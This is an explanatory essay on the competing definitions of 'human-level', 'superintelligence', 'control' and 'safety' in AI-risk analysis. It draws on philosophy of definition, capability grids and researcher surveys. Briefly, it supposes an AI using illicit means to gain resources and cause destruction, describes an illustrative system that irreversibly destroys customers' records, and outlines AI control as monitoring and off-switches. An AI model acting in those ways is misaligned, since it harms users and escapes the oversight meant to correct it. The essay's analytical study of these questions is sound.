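# Defining "human-level", "superintelligence", "control" and "safety" in the analysis of AI risk

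## What the terms are for and how to test a definition

Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) ask when AI will reach human level, whether superintelligence will follow, and whether people will be able to control such systems and use them safely. None of the main terms in these questions has a single agreed meaning. Engineers, forecasters, lawyers and companies use them in senses that suit their own work, so a claim can be true under one group's definition and false under another's. The choice of definition determines what a law covers and whether a forecast counts as correct. Until recently, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft had a clause that depended on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that is competent across most cognitive tasks.

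OpenAI illustrated the problem publicly when it released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". According to a press report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said the term was a "mission concept or spiritual concept" now that no contract depended on it. 吴 (2026) reports in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test on which Astra had its most striking score, said it did not claim that Astra was AGI. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties.

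### One claim, two readers

Take an invented case. A company has built a system, S, and says that S is human-level, under its control and safe to deploy. All figures for S are illustrations. The company's file on S contains these facts:

- On 100 tasks from office work, S does 80 at least as well as the median office worker, and 30 at least as well as the best specialist the company could hire.
- In 200 drills, staff tried to halt S in the middle of a task, and S halted every time. In ordinary operation a person reviews 2 percent of its actions before they take effect.
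- In a six-month trial with 1,000 customers, S injured nobody. It did destroy the records of three customers, permanently.

An insurance underwriter reads the file and agrees with the company on all three points, because S does most of the work as well as an ordinary worker, staff can stop it, and nobody got hurt. A safety inspector reads the same file and rejects all three, because S falls short of the specialists whose work it will take over, takes 98 of every 100 actions before anyone has looked at them, and caused losses that nobody can undo. Both have read the numbers correctly, and they expect the same things of S next year.

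In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about the meaning of some expression. His standard example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once someone distinguishes these two meanings, the parties have nothing left to argue about.

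To check whether a dispute is about words, Chalmers suggests barring the disputed word and seeing whether the parties can still state something they disagree about. If the underwriter and the inspector can't say "human-level", they are left with the numbers 80 and 30, on which they agree. If they can't say "safe", they may still disagree about whether a company should sell a product that destroys the records of three customers in a thousand. That disagreement is about acceptable risk, and a definition won't settle it. The argument about S is therefore partly about words and partly about acceptable risk, and the two parts need different treatment.

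A verbal dispute can still matter. Chalmers gives the examples of laws, contracts and promises, where people's obligations depend on what a word covers. If a statute forbids running a human-level system without a licence, the meaning of "human-level" determines whether a company running an unlicensed system is breaking the law.

Definitions divide in the same way over real systems. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper checked this claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance, but failed under those based on level of capability, a battery of human psychological tests, or efficiency in learning new skills. Under definitions based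 on economic effect, the result was undetermined because evidence that the systems were replacing workers was lacking. One person chose and scored the definitions, so someone else might find a different pattern. The disagreement between definitions is much harder to doubt, since they measure different things, such as paid work and speed of learning.

### First meanings and where the words came from

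Intelligence is roughly the ability to learn, reason and reach goals in varied situations. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in the proposal for a 1956 workshop. The workshop was based on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the proposal was used to raise money and did not define intelligence.

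Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 when discussing automated military production, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel revived it around 2002. Musser describes it as the banner of a group who wanted to build thinking machines when colleagues thought the idea eccentric. The related term "human-level AI" means AI that does what humans can do about as well as they do it. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes "human-level", which describes what a system achieves, from "human-like", which describes how it does so, and notes that neither implies the other. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans across virtually all domains. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" of 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book made "superintelligence" the standard term.

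Alignment is the match between what an AI system aims at and what the relevant people want. According to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), when programmers wrote a system's rules by hand, they treated a mismatch between its behaviour and their intentions as a bug. Talk of alignment spread in the 2010s, when researchers increasingly trained systems instead of writing their rules.

Control is roughly the ability to make a system or situation go as one intends, though theories differ on what is being controlled. The word comes from engineering, where a thermostat controls a room's temperature. Since about 2024, "AI control" has also had a narrower sense, which *Definitions*, by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, explains by contrast with alignment. Alignment is meant to keep a system's preferences from diverging from ours, while control consists of the monitoring, restraints and off-switches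 that limit the damage if they diverge anyway.

Safety can mean freedom from harm or freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and anyone defining it has to choose between the two. The term is older than AI and carries assumptions from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) draws on that tradition, in which safety emerges from how a system's components interact. On that view, finding out whether S is safe requires studying its users, its monitors and the machines it is connected to, as well as S itself. Safety also covers more than alignment, because a system perfectly aligned with what its operator wants is still dangerous if the operator is a criminal.

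### Reporting, stipulating and explicating

A descriptive definition reports how speakers already use a word, and a bad fit with that usage counts against it. A stipulative definition assigns a word a meaning, which need not match earlier usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of someone who stipulates that a "raimex" is a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. We can then be certain that raimexes are rational, but we have learned nothing about the world.

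Most serious definitions in the study of AI risk lie between these two. They keep the central uses of a word and settle the rest by decision. Rudolf Carnap, the twentieth-century philosopher of science, called this explication. In the account of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, one starts with a vague concept (the explicandum), uses examples to make clear which of its uses matter and for what purpose, and then puts a more exact concept (the explicatum) in its place. Carnap judged the replacement by four criteria:

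- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though considerable differences are allowed.
- Exactness: the rules for its use are clear enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it helps people to state general laws or make predictions.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three criteria permit. Carnap ranked this one last.

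The zoologists' concept of fish shows the trade-off between keeping a term close to its everyday meaning and making it useful for general claims. In everyday speech, a whale was once a fish. Biologists excluded whales, which moved the term away from everyday use but gave them a class of animals about which they could say many true and general things. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) gives an example of moving too far from the everyday meaning. If we defined intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres, we could measure it easily and exactly, but we would not be measuring intelligence.

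Carnap thought an explication, which replaces a vague concept with a more precise one, could be more or less satisfactory for its purpose but not correct or incorrect. He also found that people who dispute a definition are often trying to define different concepts without realizing it. In disputes about probability, some meant how strongly evidence supports a statement and others meant how often something happens in the long run, so improving either definition could not have settled the disagreement.

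Carnap's treatment of "confirm" applies directly to safety testing. P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H, and P(H | E) is its probability given evidence E. Evidence confirms a hypothesis absolutely if P(H | E) is above some stated threshold, and incrementally if P(H | E) is greater than P(H). Suppose H is the hypothesis that S will injure nobody next year, and its probability was 0.70 before the trial and is 0.80 after it. The trial confirmed H incrementally, because the probability rose, but with a threshold of 0.95 it did not confirm H absolutely. A company that announces "our trial confirmed that S injures nobody" is therefore right in the incremental sense and wrong in the absolute sense. Carl Hempel had shown that certain plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap traced this absurd result to combining principles that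 concern different senses of the word.

Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject. Carnap answered that many old problems are products of vague wording, so nothing of value is lost when they disappear. That seems right for "fish" but is less convincing for "safe". Someone who asks whether S is safe and hears that it causes 0.2 incidents per thousand hours may also have wanted to know who suffers the incidents and whether they agreed to the risk. The similarity criterion guards against this loss only if whoever proposes the definition says which uses of the old word it leaves out.

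### Tests, scales and lines

An operational definition states the test or measurement that decides whether a term applies. The physicist Percy Bridgman made the idea famous. His experiments reached pressures at which every existing gauge failed, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant at those levels. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he discussed length, which people measure with a ruler for a table and with the travel time of light for the distance to the moon. Bridgman held that, strictly, two procedures define two concepts, which should have two names, but he allowed a single name if both procedures give the same results in the range where both work. Philosophers now mostly reject the doctrine that a concept is nothing more than its measuring procedure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), but Bridgman's rule about names is still worth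 following.

Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 shows why. The test puts a model into an unfamiliar environment without telling it the rules or the goal. Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9 percent with OpenAI software that let the model keep hidden reasoning from one request to the next. 吴 argues that both figures are genuine, with the lower one closer to the ability of the model alone and the higher one closer to that of a whole optimised system. The two procedures don't meet Bridgman's condition for sharing a name, because their results for the same case differ by 37 points.

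Carnap distinguished concepts that sort things into classes ("warm"), concepts that compare ("warmer than") and concepts that measure ("25 degrees"). Concepts that measure usually support more laws and predictions. "Human-level" and "safe" sort things into classes, although what they describe mostly comes in degrees. Using a threshold to turn a scale into classes loses information. If human-level means at least 75 of the 100 tasks, systems that score 74 and 76 get different labels, while systems that score 76 and 100 get the same one. Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". Musser adds that there are at least two scales, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good.

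Even so, laws often need a yes-or-no test, which means someone has to set a threshold and keep it up to date. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed it, and the government had to update the figure six times within a decade. The rule still failed to keep computing power from the country's adversaries.

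### Sixty-nine terms for advanced AI

That case comes from *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review by the Institute for Law and AI. The review collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and groups them by what they refer to. The right-hand column below gives illustrative wording that a lawmaker might use to describe a system like S under each approach.

| Approach | What the definition picks out | Possible wording |
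|---|---|---|
| Essence | The form of the system | AI that can reason across most domains |
| Development | The scientific route to it | AI that comes from scaling up one large network |
| Societal change | Its effect on the world | AI that changes the economy as much as the steam engine did |
| Risk | A particular dangerous ability | AI that can break into a power grid unaided |

AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence belong to the first group. According to the review, such terms are useful because they are familiar and let people debate systems that do not yet exist. Its main objection to using them in regulation is that a system may acquire a dangerous ability long before it is fully general, so a law that covers only fully general systems will come too late. The review does not recommend any single definition. People define AI in order to build it, study its effects or regulate it,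 and a definition that suits one purpose may be useless for another.

### Four tests

Whatever the term, four tests catch most of the trouble.

One test of a definition is whether it decides borderline cases. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang 2019) lists a sharp boundary as one of four requirements for a working definition. Under OpenAI's charter, a system counts as AGI if it works with a high degree of autonomy and does better than people at "most economically valuable work". Suppose a highly autonomous system outperforms people in 60 of 100 occupations, and those 60 employ 45 percent of all workers. The system meets the definition if we count occupations but not if we count workers, and the charter does not specify which to count.

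A definition fails the evasion test if someone can escape it while still doing the thing that matters, or meet it without having the thing that matters. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s was supposed to keep nuclear weapons out of space and banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a weapon that would travel through space on a path that did not, strictly, count as an orbit. The psychologist Edwin Boring's definition of intelligence as what intelligence tests test can fail in the second way. It works tolerably for people, because those who do well on one kind of question tend to do well on others and at school. It can fail for AI, because engineers can build a system for the test questions and nothing else, or train it on material that contains them. Chen concludes that we can then infer little from a high score about what the system can do elsewhere.

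The smuggling test checks whether a definition already contains the conclusion. Anselm's medieval proof of God defines God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived, and argues that such a being must exist, since otherwise one could conceive of something greater. The argument depends mostly on the definition. In the same way, defining superintelligence as AI that humans cannot control makes "nobody will control superintelligence" true by definition, and as uninformative as saying that raimexes are rational. Smuggling can be harder to see when a word has two senses. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* describes how "alignment" suggests agreement with human values, while in technical work it often stands for a narrow substitute such as a model of which answers people prefer. A company can report success in the narrow sense, and its customers will understand it in the broad one. *'AI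 Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies a usage in which aligning a system just means making it better at its tasks. Under that usage, S becomes more aligned by definition as it becomes more competent. Hitchcock's guide to definitions counts advocacy among the ordinary reasons for defining a term, so it is worth asking who wrote the definition and what they gain from the conclusion. Aguilera Briones includes that question in the assessment, but rightly warns that an author who stands to gain is not necessarily wrong.

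A definition passes the purpose test if it serves the job at hand. A ministry that wants early warning of risky systems might set the line for S at 50 tasks out of 100 and accept false alarms. A court deciding whether the company broke its licence needs a line on which independent examiners would agree, and false alarms there would be unjust. Aguilera Briones adds the jobs of forecasting, which needs a quantity with a measurable trend, and giving people a shared vocabulary, which can be quite vague. Purpose also affects what a term should cover. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue from the purpose of the concept of AI safety that it should include bias, surveillance and economic harm as well as catastrophes.

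The tests can conflict, because a more precise definition is usually easier to evade. For example, the treaty's term "in orbit" was fairly exact. A vaguer ban on weapons "in space" would have been harder to evade but also harder to apply.

### How exact is exact enough?

The Institute's review points out that environmental policy works even though nobody has a settled definition of "the environment". Carnap would have agreed with the principle, since he thought a concept needs explication only when it is too inexact for the purpose.

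The exact definition of "human-level" matters when a system meets some proposed definitions but not others. Suppose the serious proposals set the threshold somewhere between 50 and 95 tasks out of 100. A system that manages 10 fails under all of them, and a system that manages 99 passes under all of them. Someone who compares a chess program with a machine that outdoes every human institution can therefore use the term loosely. S manages 80, so whether it counts as human-level depends on which definition is used.

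This makes the loose usage reasonably defensible in much of the older literature, where writers mostly compared the narrow programs of their day with hypothetical machines far more capable than humans. It is less so now that real systems fall within the disputed range. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath but 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test modelled on office processes. The choice of tasks alone can determine whether a system like this meets a definition.

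The other option is to stop using the terms. Some writers on AI risk advise against the phrase "human-level intelligence" because it suggests a single scale with an important threshold at the human level. In fact there are many abilities, and nothing special need happen at that level. The phrase also leads people to dismiss a system because it cannot compose music, which a dangerous system need not do, or because the best human experts still beat it, though by that standard no human has human-level intelligence either. And it leads some readers to think that the danger begins with consciousness. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more formally that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition, because "human" specifies no fixed population, tasks or resources. Writers can instead state the capability they mean. Holden Karnofsky, for instance, wrote about AI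 that could automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, and argued that such a system could transform the world whether or not it counted as AGI.

This advice applies Chalmers's method and is good for risk analysis, but it has limits. The replacement may also be vague ("automate" to what standard, and with how much supervision?), and then it needs replacing too. A judge or regulator also cannot drop a word that is already in a statute. The Institute's review adds a political reason for keeping "AGI" in use: several leading companies say they are trying to build it, and the public can hardly hold them to account for that goal, or reject it, without naming it. Where a word has to stay, Chalmers suggests numbering its senses. The underwriter can then report that S is human-level₁, and the inspector that it is not human-level₂, without contradicting each other.

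## Specifying what "human-level" means

Numbering the senses of "human-level" lets the underwriter and the inspector stop contradicting each other, but someone still has to write down what each sense requires. *Human-Level AI* (2014), by AI Impacts, a research group that also runs large surveys of AI researchers, is a good place to start. It begins with AI that can "reproduce" roughly what a human can do and lists what this leaves open, including which human characteristics count, how many of them, what "reproduce" means and how much the system may cost to run.

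### Which humans and which tasks

People differ so much at most tasks that "as good as a human" means little until the writer says which people. The table shows S's results against four comparison classes. All the figures are illustrative, and the 80 and the 30 are already in the company's file.

| Comparison class | Tasks, out of 100, that S does at least as well |
|---|---|
| Typical adult | 95 |
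| Median office worker | 80 |
| Office worker at the 90th percentile | 45 |
| Best specialist the company could hire | 30 |

The typical adult is a poor standard for skilled work. Most adults cannot draft a contract, so a system that drafts bad contracts outperforms most of them. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts only adults who have the skill in question. It would compare a system's written English only with that of people literate and fluent in English. A 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used "the median human paid to do that task in 2019". Specifying the year keeps the standard from rising as technology improves, since office workers now use software that their predecessors lacked. The comparison class can also be a whole organisation,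 though that matters mainly for superintelligence.

The same survey required machines to do more than 90 percent of the tasks it took from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. A definition that requires every task is usually too strict. AI Impacts gives the example of waiters. If a few diners insist on a human waiter, AI cannot compete for the whole job, but this hardly matters to anyone else. Some writers instead consider only the skills, such as the ability to do AI research, that matter for one particular question.

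A list of paid tasks can omit abilities such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, which Morris and colleagues point out may have no clear economic value. They also leave out physical tasks because robotics lags behind, but they expect a general system to learn new skills and know when to ask for help. Others include physical tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, proposed cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen as one test for AGI, and a system without a robot would fail it however intelligent it was. S has only done office work, so its maker can claim at most that it is "human-level at office work".

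### With what tools

Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in a comparison may use tools, including AI tools. They suggest that the answer depends on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, we should compare it with a driver who has modern driver assistance, because that is the driver it would replace.

Suppose the office workers in S's trial had a word processor and a spreadsheet but no AI, and S matched their median on 80 tasks. Against workers with an ordinary AI assistant, S might match the median on only 55. An employer considering giving the work to S needs the second figure, while the first better measures how far machines have caught up with people working without AI.

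A definition should also state who operates the machine, with what software, and how much human help it gets. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert in principle but perhaps only competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best work. Some definitions refer to "unaided machines", and S may not be one if the people who review 2 percent of its actions correct its mistakes.

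### At what cost and speed

In ordinary use, "human-level AI" can mean AI that does what a human does, whatever the cost, or AI that does it for what it costs to hire a human. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, warned that people often imagine the two arriving together only because they have no separate words for them. The first kind could come years earlier and should matter much less to the economy.

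Suppose S does a financial analyst's work as well as the analyst, but an hour's worth of the work costs $400 when S does it and $60 when the analyst does. S is then human-level if we ignore cost, but not if we require it to cost no more than the analyst. If the cost of running S falls fourfold each year, it will be 400/4^*t* dollars after *t* years, and will reach $60 when *t* = log(400/60)/log 4, or about 1.4 years. S will then meet the cost requirement too, without having become any more capable.

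How soon it changes depends on the cost condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) allowed a running cost of up to five times that of equivalent human labour in its definition of AGI. A stricter condition would also count the cost of supervision. In the last row of the table below, the analyst spends 40 minutes checking each hour's worth of S's work, which leaves only 20 dollars for S.

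| Cost condition | S may cost | S meets it after |
|---|---|---|
| Any cost | No limit | Already meets it |
| Five times human cost | 300 dollars | 2.5 months |
| Human cost | 60 dollars | 16 months |
| Human cost, including checking | 20 dollars | 26 months |

If costs only halved each year, S would take 33 months to reach 60 dollars. A forecast of human-level AI at human cost therefore depends partly on how prices change.

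Speed is a separate condition. S might cost 400 dollars for a task that takes the analyst an hour because it costs 400 dollars an hour and works as fast as the analyst, or because it costs 40 dollars an hour and takes ten hours. Two years of falling prices would make both versions cheap, but the slow one would still take ten hours to do the task. AI Impacts warns that an early system may be slow as well as expensive, which makes it hard to predict how long the gap between the two kinds of human-level AI would last.

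AI Impacts recommends the human-cost meaning for questions about job losses, rapid economic growth or an AI industry that speeds itself up by legitimate means, because firms will not replace an analyst who costs 60 dollars an hour with a machine that costs 400. It recommends the any-cost meaning for questions about how people will react to such a machine, or whether it might use illicit means to gain resources and cause destruction. Running one copy of S day and night would cost about 3.5 million dollars a year. A bank could not justify that expense to replace an analyst, but an intelligence service or a large criminal group could afford it. Cost matters again if the danger depends on many copies running at once, since a thousand copies would cost 3.5 billion dollars a year now and about 220 million dollars a year in two years.

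### Matching people or replacing them

AI Impacts imagines an AI that replaces every hairdresser and gives haircuts that are slightly worse but very cheap. If this AI doesn't count as human-level, AI could take over all human work without reaching human level. If it does count, it is hard to say which other machines should. We can't count every machine whose products people would rather buy than a human's, because many ordinary machines already meet that standard.

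Studies of automation often use a lower standard than matching human performance. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60 percent in mid-2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect models to complete most text-based tasks at "minimally sufficient quality" 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030. Quoting the 97 percent as a forecast of human-level AI would change the standard, since a typical worker presumably does better than the minimum. For predicting job losses, though, minimum quality may be the right standard, because many employers will accept adequate work if it is cheap enough.

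Other thresholds, including two from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, are based on which workforce a company would keep rather than on whether AI matches humans. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. An AI could pass either test while doing some parts of the job worse than people if it made up for this elsewhere, for example by running forty experiments in the time a person needs for one.

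These thresholds are close to what matters for the pace of AI research, and they don't require a list of tasks. Their weakness is that real companies use people and AI together and don't have to choose between them, so an observer has to guess which they would give up if they had to.

### Why the first human-level system would be superhuman

Suppose we keep matching as the standard and require an AI to be at least as good as a human at every skill. Its abilities will have improved at different rates, so by the time the weakest reaches human level, the others will be far above it. Here is an illustrative profile for S, where 100 is a skilled person's level on each skill and every score grows by 30 percent a year.

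| Skill | Now | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 400 | 676 |
| Recall of facts | 250 | 423 |
| Writing | 120 | 203 |
| Long-range planning | 60 | 101 |

S becomes human-level in this sense after two years, when planning passes 100. By then it writes about twice as well as a skilled person and is further ahead in the other two. Grace objected that the term brings to mind a machine competing with us on equal terms, when it describes one we would ordinarily call extremely superhuman.

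AI Impacts considered defining human-level AI as AI that is competitive with humans overall, with some skills above ours and some below, but found this hard to define in a useful way. Companies will already pay more for some machines than they pay a person, and by that measure a microscope might be superhuman. A machine can be worth as much as a human without having the traits that the discussion is about, such as agency or a tendency to put people out of work. AI Impacts therefore keeps the "at least as good" definition, but warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any system meets it. In the example, a danger that needed only excellent writing and recall would be present two years before S counted as human-level.

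### Levels of performance and generality

A single "human-level" threshold hides most of the variation in what AI systems can do. Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, replaced it with a grid that rates systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does compared with skilled adults, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it does that well. The example systems in the grid date from 2023.

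| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Online services that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None in 2023 |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None in 2023 |
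| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None in 2023; the grid's name for this cell is artificial superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues place a general system at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. They judge a system by what it can do, whether or not it has been deployed, because law, ethics or custom may keep a capable system out of use.

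Established definitions of AGI are also far apart on the grid. Morris and colleagues place Shane Legg's AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, at level 2 (the 50th percentile). They place the AGI of OpenAI's charter at level 4 (the 99th percentile).

S's level depends on what share of tasks counts as "most". S reaches the median on 80 tasks and the 90th percentile on 45. If "most" means more than half, S is Competent. But Morris and colleagues write that the required share will probably be very high, though below 100 percent, and they don't specify it. At 90 percent, S would drop to Emerging. Both ratings assume that the 100 office tasks represent cognitive tasks in general, including learning new skills. If they don't, S belongs in the narrow column. Percentiles also rank people without measuring the distance between them, so a program slightly better than the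 world champion and one that the champion could never beat are both at level 5.

### What the surveys asked

The best-known forecasts of human-level AI come from the surveys that AI Impacts has run since 2016. The surveys include two questions about machines outperforming people at everything, and the definitions in these questions look almost interchangeable.

In the surveys, *high-level machine intelligence* arrives once machines without human help can do every task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than human workers. *Full automation of labor* arrives once every occupation is "fully automatable", meaning that machines without human help can do each one "better and more cheaply than human workers". Both definitions exclude work for which "being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as serving on a jury, and end with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

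Both definitions are strict in that they cover everything and require machines to outperform people at a lower cost. But they are vague about whether "human workers" means average workers or the best ones, and whether those workers may use AI themselves.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the autumn 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Questions were assigned at random, with 1,714 people answering the one about tasks and 774 the one about occupations. Half the respondents gave the probability that the milestone would arrive by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which it would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving. The team fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The table shows the year in which the averaged curve reached 50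 percent in each round, as given in *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an essay by a former AI Impacts employee.

| Round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In every round of the survey, researchers predicted that full automation, when machines can do every occupation, would come at least two generations after high-level machine intelligence, when machines can do every task. It should come no later, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one complicated task. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found this gap among the 352 researchers in the first round.

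Different people answered the two questions, so no individual need have contradicted themselves. But respondents were assigned to the questions at random, which made the groups alike, so something in the questions must have produced the difference. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the raw 2023 answers and found the same difference, so averaging did not create it. The median answer for the time until a 50 percent chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations.

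Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they and the essay offer several candidates:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain the gap if researchers expected a catastrophe, but the essay doubts that most of them read so closely.
- Respondents may have thought about adoption when they read "automation of labor", despite the instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review by specialists, makes this very mistake when it describes full automation as requiring economic deployment.
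- "Task" may suggest something mental, narrow and well specified, while "occupation" brings in physical work and vague responsibilities.
- Before the question about occupations, respondents had to date the automation of four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher. These are harder than most of the example tasks that the other group saw, and may have coloured the answer.

The essay's best guess is that it has to do with what people imagine a task to be. The last two candidates fit that guess and seem the most plausible, though nobody has tested them separately.

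Whatever the cause, the wording and setting of the question moved the date by 69 years. The forecast for tasks moved by only 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Asking for probabilities instead of years also shifted the forecast for tasks, with the 50 percent point 34 years away in one format and 17 in the other. The claim that "researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" gives the answer to only one of the two questions, and Adamczewski found that the other answer gets far less attention. He recommends combining them, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. This stops people from choosing the date they like. However, if respondents understood the questions differently, the combined date is not a forecast for either milestone, and Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining them is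 an improvement.

These dates are now mainly of historical interest. AI Impacts has since published a 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and its summary includes the phrase "sooner than we thought". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts, though more accurate than most, had underestimated the pace of progress.

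In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel of experts a much fuller definition. AGI had to be commercially available and, within the cost limit mentioned above, outperform a 90th-percentile professional by 2025 standards on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. The definition leaves little unspecified, but the forecasts are for when a majority of panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, which may be some time after it does.

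Six months later, Lifland and colleagues forecast their Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Definitions explain part of the 23-year difference, because automating one profession requires less than outperforming strong professionals in all of them. But Lifland and colleagues also expect automated AI researchers to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. AI would then presumably outperform strong professionals in the other fields before 2050, so the forecasts would differ even under a shared definition.

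### Does "human" name a fixed point?

Some critics think the term "human-level" is flawed however it is specified. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the term has two core problems. First, people differ so widely in every kind of cognitive work that there is no human level. Second, intelligence has many dimensions, so even if each had a human level, an AI would be far above it on some and well below it on others.

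Aguirre deals with the variation among people by stipulating tiers. "Human-competitive" AI does a broad range of tasks at the level of a typical professional, "expert-competitive" AI does most tasks at expert level, and "full" AGI does roughly all intellectual tasks at or above expert level. No single person is that good, as Aguirre says, but the standard is still clear enough to use. Similarly, "taller than the median Dutch man" is a definite standard even though people's heights vary.

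Because capability has many dimensions, a definition of "human-level" also needs a rule for combining scores. The rule can require a system to meet the human standard on every task, on most tasks, or on those that matter for a particular danger. Combining scores discards information, so a careful writer will publish the capability profile alongside the overall result.

*The Relativity of AGI* extends the complaint to AGI, treating it as a property a system has only relative to a family of tasks, a weighting of those tasks, a measure of performance and a resource budget. Without these, the claim that a system is AGI is undefined, which is worse than false. This is a sound criticism of most press releases, but anyone can specify the four things it asks for. For S, we could specify these 100 office tasks, weighted equally, with success defined as work at least as good as the median office worker's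 and a budget of up to 400 dollars per hour's worth of work. If we also require success on at least 75 tasks, "S is human-level" is a definite and true statement.

The paper also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the weighting of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI. This can happen to S only if its score is near the threshold. S succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks by weight, so moving 6 percent of the weight from tasks it can do to tasks it can't would lower its score to 74, below the threshold. But a shift of that size can lower a score by at most 6 points, so a system at 95 would still pass comfortably. The result is a good reason to distrust narrow passes and to ask who chose the weights.

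A stipulated definition works only if people read it, and in the surveys of AI researchers, a plain instruction to think about feasibility may not have stopped specialists from thinking about adoption. Newspapers will drop the conditions. People should be more likely to quote the main condition if it is part of a short label, such as "median-worker level at office tasks", than if it is in a footnote to "human-level".

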